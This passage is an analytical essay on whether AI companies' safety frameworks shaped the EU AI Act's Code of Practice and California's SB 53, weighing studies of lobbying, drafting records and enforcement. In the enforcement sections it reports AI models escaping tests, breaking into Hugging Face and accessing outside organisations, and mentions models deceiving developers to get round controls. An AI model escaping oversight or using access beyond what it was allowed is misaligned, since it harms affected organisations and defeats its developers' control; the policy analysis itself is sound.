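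The two most common categories were influence over public discussion and knowledge, and "elusion of law". The first includes hyping the technology, playing down its risks, and governments repeating the industry's framing. The second covers violations or self-serving readings of existing law on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The most common arguments accompanying these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15, followed by appeals to national interest and to competitiveness.

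The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They found lobbying in ten of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only two of the 75 from Reuters. They selected Reuters stories whose headlines contained certain words, including "antitrust" and the names of large technology companies. This may partly explain why breaches of competition law and similar disputes feature so prominently.

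The numbers also depend on who read the articles. Two people coded every article separately. Before comparing notes, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This made the coding more careful, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team using the same definitions could have produced quite different numbers.

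More importantly, these mechanisms can occur without capture. A company that breaks a privacy law, for example, has not thereby influenced a policymaker. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat the matter as an emergency. The study is better evidence of what journalists report about the industry's behaviour than of its effects.

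Birhane and colleagues do not list the 100 articles, and none of the coded cases they describe concerns a frontier safety framework, but some of their categories could apply to one. They define "ethics washing" as posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action, and "standard setting in consortia" as companies dictating practices without involving other affected groups. They also recorded an argument for self-regulation, in which companies accept the need for rules but prefer their own non-binding pledges. This argument was among the less common ones they recorded, even though the sample included the weeks around the Seoul summit, where companies made such pledges.

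In these articles, the industry mostly resists regulation. This is more consistent with the complaint that companies keep rules weak than with the idea that they wrote the rules by supplying the template. The same company could do both, but the news study contains little information about the template.

### What companies put in writing

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing a final version. The comments are public, so they offer a rare view of what companies tell officials. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues used them in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) to look for information capture, in which companies gain an advantage by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material.

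They collected 40 federal dockets, the files that agencies open for proposed rules or requests for information. All were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. After removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations that human readers had marked in a test set. They then compared businesses with other types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

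Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many, with government bodies and civil society groups in between. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. About half of the business comments did so at least once, which was not reliably different from other groups. Just 38 organisations, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of the research that businesses cited, 16% was their own, compared with 40% for universities, which contradicts the paper's statement that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out for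 how much of their self-cited research had not been peer reviewed at the time, at 64% against 39% for universities, though the business figure rests on just 117 citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This does not rule out capture by AI developers, because "business" here includes firms of every kind, and the few that build frontier models could behave quite differently. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, also cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so firms may leave much of the legal argument to them.

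Counting citations also misses the information that gives developers their advantage. A company that describes its own unpublished tests of a dangerous capability has nothing to cite, and officials have nothing to check its account against. A comment with few sources could therefore be poorly informed, or it could come from the only organisation that has the information. Citation counts also cannot test Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards, since a single persuasive claim would be enough.

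The main limitation is that many of the dockets had not led to regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed anything. The rules that draw on the frameworks also came from the European Union, California and New York, not from federal dockets.

### From influence to cause

To show that influence caused a rule, a researcher has to estimate what officials would have done without it. Interviews can help if the interviewee was present when officials made the decision, but few of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed were in a position to know why officials chose one option over another. News articles rarely cover the decision itself. Comments record what companies asked for in public, which may differ from what they asked for in meetings.

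Even a complete record of comments can leave it unclear whether a company influenced a rule. Tran and colleagues review research on other federal rules, where scholars could compare the comments with the final text. Some studies found that businesses had disproportionate influence, while others found at best a weak link between what commenters requested and what the rules contained. The political scientist Alexander Love examined 854 rules and found that about two-thirds of the time an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love explains as a way to build a record that will stand up in court. So a regulator who refers to Anthropic's policy has not necessarily followed it.

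*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many groups besides the AI industry, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. This is a fair point about AI regulation in general, but it applies less to capability thresholds, because few of those groups have much at stake in how a company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons. On thresholds, the developers' main competition for influence came from researchers and safety organisations, some of which had helped to design the frameworks and wanted governments to adopt something like them. When companies and independent experts recommend the same thing, it is very hard to tell whose advice officials took.

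Company frameworks probably shaped what officials considered, because the frameworks were available early, worked out in detail and backed by firms with unusual access and knowledge. The evidence so far does not show that officials would otherwise have chosen something different. The most promising way to look for such evidence is to compare provisions dropped or softened in successive drafts of the EU code and the state bills with what the companies were asking for at the time.

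## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU is a promising place to look for evidence of influence because the experts who wrote its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI published three drafts before the final text, and campaigners obtained some of the papers in which companies asked for changes. The Code also allows a first test of premise 2, that public rules took over the companies' capability thresholds and response plans, and here the critics are largely right. Companies that sign the Code must write a document much like a company framework, and each decides how much risk is acceptable. But the Code also contains duties that went beyond most companies' own policies, including some that the industry resisted.

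### What the Act requires

The AI Act became law in 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 51 defines a category of models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. The Act sets this compute threshold but no capability thresholds.

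Article 55 gives the providers of these models (the companies that put them on the EU market) four duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act defines systemic risk broadly to include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

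These duties are vague. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, observed that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require such evaluations and that nobody had yet set standards for them. They also noted that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already based on evaluations. Anyone filling in the details would find a worked example in the companies' own documents.

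Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the details. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, organises the drafting and may invite providers to take part. Civil society groups and academics may support the process. Until formal European standards exist, a provider can rely on a code to show that it meets Article 55. One that doesn't follow a code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

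Signing is therefore voluntary but attractive. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. However, under the Code's first stated objective, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models in general, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

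### The Code beside the company frameworks

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) opens with a commitment to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework". The table compares the final text with the companies' own policies, mostly as described in METR's comparison of twelve companies.

| Element | Company frameworks | The Code | Taken over or added | What the provider decides |
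|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Nine of twelve companies set capability thresholds | Measurable risk tiers defined by capability, at least one of them above the model's current level | Taken over, in a stricter form | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities, with efforts to draw out the model's best performance | State-of-the-art tests, plus an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is | Tests taken over, risk estimate added | Which tests to run and how to express the estimate |
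| Mitigations | Deployment safeguards in all twelve | "Appropriate" safeguards that hold up under attack | Taken over | Which safeguards to use; the Code gives only examples |
| Security | Protection of model weights in eleven | A stated goal covering outside attackers and insiders, with a detailed list of measures | Taken over, detail added | Whether to guard against stronger attackers, and which equivalent measures to substitute |
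| Halting | Conditions for halting deployment in nine, development in eight | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable | Taken over and extended to every signatory | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Outside assessment | OpenAI may consult outside experts, who have no vote | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | Added as a general duty | Whom to appoint and what to do about their findings |
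| Reporting | Anthropic's executives inform its board and trust | Framework and model reports go to the AI Office, as do reports of serious incidents | Added | How much to publish |
| Revision | All twelve provide for it | A review at least once a year, a dated list of changes, and notice to the AI Office | Taken over, deadlines added | What to change |

The Code's chapter and company policies were similar enough for one document to serve both purposes. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework that draws mainly on the chapter and secondarily on METR's own list of elements common to company policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched company practices to the chapter's measures.

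But the drafters could have taken the Code's structure from the Seoul commitments of May 2024 instead of the companies' documents. In those commitments, companies promised governments that they would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The Code's rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk closely resembles that promise, and Article 56 directs the AI Office to take account of international approaches. The promise itself, however, drew heavily on the earliest company frameworks.

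The lists of dangers also overlap, though not perfectly. Signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Google DeepMind's framework covers all four in some form. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but three months later the Code required every signatory to assess something very similar, so the EU did not simply copy OpenAI's list.

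Several of the additions are substantive. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. The Code requires providers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, though a one-word score such as "moderate" is enough.

The duty to use outside evaluators is firmer. A provider can skip it if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified. After release, the provider must also give independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of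 their findings for more than 30 business days.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Almost everything in the chapter depends on whether a risk is "acceptable", and the Code leaves each provider to define that word. The procedure goes like this:

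1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that its model could pose.
2. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines tiers in terms of what a model can do. For other risks it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound.
4. It tests the model, estimates the risk, and applies its criteria with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail.
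5. If the risk is acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

Two companies could follow these steps and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. One might consider a model unacceptable if it gives a novice any meaningful help in making a bioweapon, while the other might object only if the model can guide the novice through the whole process. The Code contains no number or description that would show which company is wrong.

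The provider's freedom has limits, though. It must set its tiers before it knows how the model will score, and must defend them to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks was the highest in its Preparedness Framework, so a framework that ended there would no longer have satisfied the Code once Astra had reached that level. The provider must also estimate when it will reach the next tier.

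Under a voluntary framework, by contrast, a company does not have to persuade anyone else that its thresholds are justified. Whether this difference matters in practice depends on how hard the AI Office challenges companies' justifications. If its staff check only that the tiers and a written justification exist, the Code will do little more than give official approval to thresholds that companies set themselves.

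The glossary makes that outcome more likely in some places than in others. It defines "best practice" as whatever is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The companies' shared habits therefore partly set the standard they must meet, which builds legal endogeneity into the definitions. Best practice can be sufficient where the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, as it does for tiers and safeguards, if it also achieves the intended purpose. But a provider has to go beyond best practice where the Code requires the "state of the art", as it does for evaluations and for the framework as a whole. The companies therefore have most influence over the standard for the tiers, where a public authority's judgement would matter most.

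On premise 2, the Code adopted almost all of the frameworks' structure and made it stricter, but it adopted no company's specific thresholds and let each company keep its own.

### How the experts drafted it

Experts appointed by the Commission, not companies, drafted the code. The Commission appointed thirteen of them in September 2024 to lead four working groups. Nine wrote the Safety and Security chapter, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the nine described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025.

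About 1,000 people and organisations took part, but not on the same terms. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed three channels for feedback on the final round: a survey, working group meetings, and workshops for model providers. The complaint about access centres on the workshops.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process in spring 2025, using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the chairs met providers in dedicated workshops, and that US companies made up nearly half of those invited. Fifteen were on the list, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigation's sources, never received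 the minutes they had been promised.

In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally took the top ten. A staff member of the free-speech group Article 19 said participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. She said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

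In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants in the drafting process "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, but headcount matters less when a company can make its case directly to the person drafting a clause.

The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with a series of workshops to which only providers were invited. The workshops had an obvious practical purpose, since the providers would have to carry out the Code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain gave the investigators a better defence than the Commission's own. He suggested that the arrangement could be seen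 as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, and the Commission had done so while giving providers direct access.

Unequal access apparently continued to the end of the drafting. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

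The investigators also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the process. Wavestone, which led the group, had helped roll out Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells services built on the big providers' models. The third member, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Microsoft and Meta among its paying corporate members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman.

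The case about the consultants is weaker. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, managed communications and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments would give them a chance to skew the result, but the investigators identified no passage that the consultants had skewed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

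### Discrimination, from draft to draft

Large-scale illegal discrimination is the best item for testing whether the companies' influence changed the Code, because readers can compare the drafts with the requests.

The second draft, of December 2024, divided risks into two groups. Providers had to identify and reduce "systemic risks", but "additional risks" were only for their consideration. Large-scale illegal discrimination was in the compulsory group. Google and Microsoft then sent papers to EU member states asking for it to be moved to the optional one. Their wording was identical, so they had evidently coordinated or worked from a common text. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it as they had asked. Providers now had to examine it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

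The timing supports the critics' case, but it doesn't prove that the request caused the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and even a modest model can discriminate when an employer uses it to sort job applications. An expert with no sympathy for Google could have concluded that discrimination didn't belong among the systemic risks, although another could have pointed out that the same definition mentions fundamental rights by name. The chairs also faced political pressure from the Commission, which had made deregulation a priority, and from the US government, which sent its own letter objecting to the Code.

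Birhane and colleagues write that each stage diluted the Code until protections for human rights were optional. That describes the third draft much better than the final text, which partly reversed the dilution. Signatories must now list possible systemic risks in five categories, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. They must then analyse these risks, decide which are systemic, and describe this process in their report to the AI Office.

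So a provider must look for such risks but need not find any. It can go through the list, conclude that discrimination by its model is not specific to advanced capabilities, and do nothing further on that point. It cannot exclude the risk of biological weapons this way. The final text is therefore weaker on discrimination than the second draft but stronger than the third.

The partial reversal complicates a simple story of capture. Between the third draft and the final text, civil society groups protested in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". Anyone who credits Google with a change that followed its request must also credit the protesters with a change that followed their protests. Both sides probably had some influence, but the companies got more of what they wanted, and the resulting division of risks looks a lot like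 the one in their own frameworks.

The negotiations over the Act support the critics more than the drafts of the code do. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) described how large technology companies, with support from major member states, pressed during the negotiations to limit the regulation of general-purpose models. The group later wrote that negotiators weakened most of the binding duties during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. If that is right, the companies' largest success came before any of the thirteen experts had been appointed. The evidence comes from a campaign group with a settled view of the industry, although the group worked from internal documents.

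### What the companies did not get

Meta refused to sign the Code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. The text did change, but Meta still refused. Its refusal was not a rejection of safety frameworks as such, since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists a version of Meta's own framework dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Code appeared. Meta was willing to have thresholds it could change at will, but not to defend them to the AI Office under this Code.

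Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral all agreed to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. This suggests that the chapter modelled on company frameworks was the easiest part to accept. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies in general had pushed back against outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright.

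Outside evaluation is in the final text despite that resistance, as are the incident deadlines and the duty to give the AI Office unredacted documents. A fully captured process would presumably have produced a code without them. The companies may have obtained exceptions, such as the one for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator, but there is no public evidence of who asked for it.

Because the code was voluntary, the companies also had leverage outside the workshops. One civil society representative told the investigators, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke". The investigators also reported that Google had cast doubt on its own participation. The drafters needed a text that the main providers would accept, and everyone involved knew it. Meta's refusal to sign shows that the chairs didn't concede everything, but not how much they conceded in advance to get the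 other companies to sign.

### Enforcement in 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has had powers with no counterpart in any company framework. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

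The first test came almost at once, after two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

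The AI Office did not simply accept the companies' paperwork in its first known case, although legal endogeneity would predict that it would. This points away from capture, but a single case from the first three months of enforcement is weak evidence, especially since the incidents were already in the news.

The harder problem is whether the Act applies to the two incidents, which both happened during internal tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that an agent had been put into service because it had escaped.

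A Commission official said anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official considered the Act enforceable, however, once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison doesn't settle how to read the exemption. Scannell's reading of the words "testing" and "development" is plainer, but the Commission has the better claim about the law's purpose, since a rule on systemic risk that did not cover an actual break-in would be strange. No court has decided the matter.

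On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had said publicly only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had not yet found that either company broke the law, and it had fined nobody under these rules.

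The dispute matters because the Act may cover less of a model's development than the Code does. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They promise not to continue development if the risk is unacceptable, and to isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out. But the Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. If Scannell is right, these promises are about as voluntary before release as they were in the companies' own frameworks. If the official is right, a provider may have to answer for them, but only after a model has escaped and done some harm in Europe.

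## US state laws and federal proposals

The EU lets each company choose its own capability thresholds but makes it defend them to a public office. California and New York leave companies more freedom. A large developer there must publish and follow a frontier safety framework (from January 2027 in New York), but no official has to approve its thresholds.

California adopted this arrangement after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. Several companies commented in writing on both bills, and legislative staff recorded many of the changes to them, so the evidence about influence is better here than in most of the debate.

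### The bill that California rejected

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. The bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a "safety and security protocol".

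Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill also prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for repeat offences.

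Under SB 1047, developers would still have written their own capability thresholds. But their protocols would have had to meet a public, though vague, standard, the legal duty of reasonable care, so a court could have decided that a company had set a threshold too high.

Several large developers opposed the bill or wanted it changed. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support the current version. It wanted to keep the bill's protocols, which it considered similar in spirit to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. But it objected to letting the state judge the protocols before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic proposed that California require each large developer to publish a protocol, let the developer decide its contents, and punish the developer for misrepresenting or ignoring it. A developer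 would also share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

Anthropic had a reasonable argument, although a company would naturally prefer to write its own rules. Its leaders spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. An agency that set detailed requirements at that stage might well have written poor practices into law.

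The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments in August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign the bill.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date. It supported developing frontier models safely, but argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It said a set of state laws would spread that expertise too thinly. In an earlier letter to Wiener, Meta complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites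 a legislative analysis that listed Google as opposed unless amended and IBM as fully opposed.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and he wanted a law based more firmly on evidence. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also covers only the largest models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue.

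### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on that report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

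California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

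Only large developers need a framework. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its capability thresholds, responds when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, report serious incidents, and follow the rules on whistleblowers.

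Most of the ten subjects were already common in company policies when METR compared them, and by its own account the legislature was codifying existing practice. In the law's findings, it credits the major developers with voluntarily making published frameworks an "industry best practice." It adds that not all developers provide enough consistent information, which is why it made publication compulsory.

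The legislature did write its own definition of catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
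- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, concerns harms on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. California evidently did not copy those figures, and its lower bar may also require a company to set thresholds for dangers that its voluntary framework does not cover.

The closest the law comes to setting a capability threshold is its reference to "expert-level" help with a weapon. This description determines which risks a company's framework must address. The law requires no automatic response when a model can provide such help, so the company decides how to respond.

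Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish these employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the problem.

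### One threshold under the law

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which its model Astra reached in August 2026, makes a useful test. Suppose that the threshold is in the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53. (OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, and a promise that appears only in a voluntary document would not carry the same penalty.)

SB 53 lets OpenAI set the threshold as high as it likes and decide whether a model has crossed it. The framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but a company could apparently comply by explaining that it uses none. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. The law gives the state no express power to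 test the model.

When OpenAI releases a model like Astra, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. Before release, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law would therefore have let the company say nothing to the public about Astra's abilities until the day it was released, unless OpenAI's own framework promised otherwise.

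If OpenAI failed to follow its plan, for instance by continuing development after promising to halt, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that needs a framework. Before SB 53, though, a company could abandon its framework without risking any such penalty.

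OpenAI could also rewrite the plan. It could act on the new text immediately, without anyone's permission, and would have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. A company that expected to miss a commitment could therefore change the commitment first, although it would have to explain the change publicly. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about the framework, including about the company's compliance with it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

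SB 53's incident rules have a gap that became visible in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company would rarely do. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An earlier draft also counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That wording might well have covered the Hugging Face incident.

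### What the companies asked for and what they got

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic listed the changes it wanted to SB 1047. The table compares seven of those requests with the last version of the bill and with the law that California later passed.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, last version | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | For the company to decide | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | For the company to decide, within ten subjects |
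| Enforcement before any harm | Mainly for failing to publish or follow a plan, or misrepresenting it | Attorney General can seek court orders to enforce the whole bill | For missing documents or reports, misleading statements, and breaking the company's own plan |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New regulator | None | Board of Frontier Models | None; existing offices do the work |
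| Whistleblowers | No new rules for contractors | Broader protection than Anthropic wanted | Employees with safety duties only |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Remove | Kept | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | A poor plan counts against the company | A poor plan counts against the company | No such rule |

SB 53 matches Anthropic's position in six of the seven rows. It gives companies the freedom that Anthropic requested, but not the shared liability that was supposed to accompany it. Anthropic had described that liability as the core of its proposal, and warned in its August letter that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

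Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter that the committee quoted for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". It pointed out that the requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did, and argued that without them competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters.

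In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to include the EU's Code of Practice and agreements with a federal testing centre among the ways a developer could comply. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI proposed treating companies that signed the Code as presumptively compliant with California's rules. SB 53 has a much narrower provision, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule in place of the state's own, but only for incident reports and only if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

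A year later, OpenAI's position had shifted. Goryachev reports that on 22 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring during training and testing, and tougher cybersecurity rules. It cited the escape of its own model as evidence that voluntary self-policing had not been enough.

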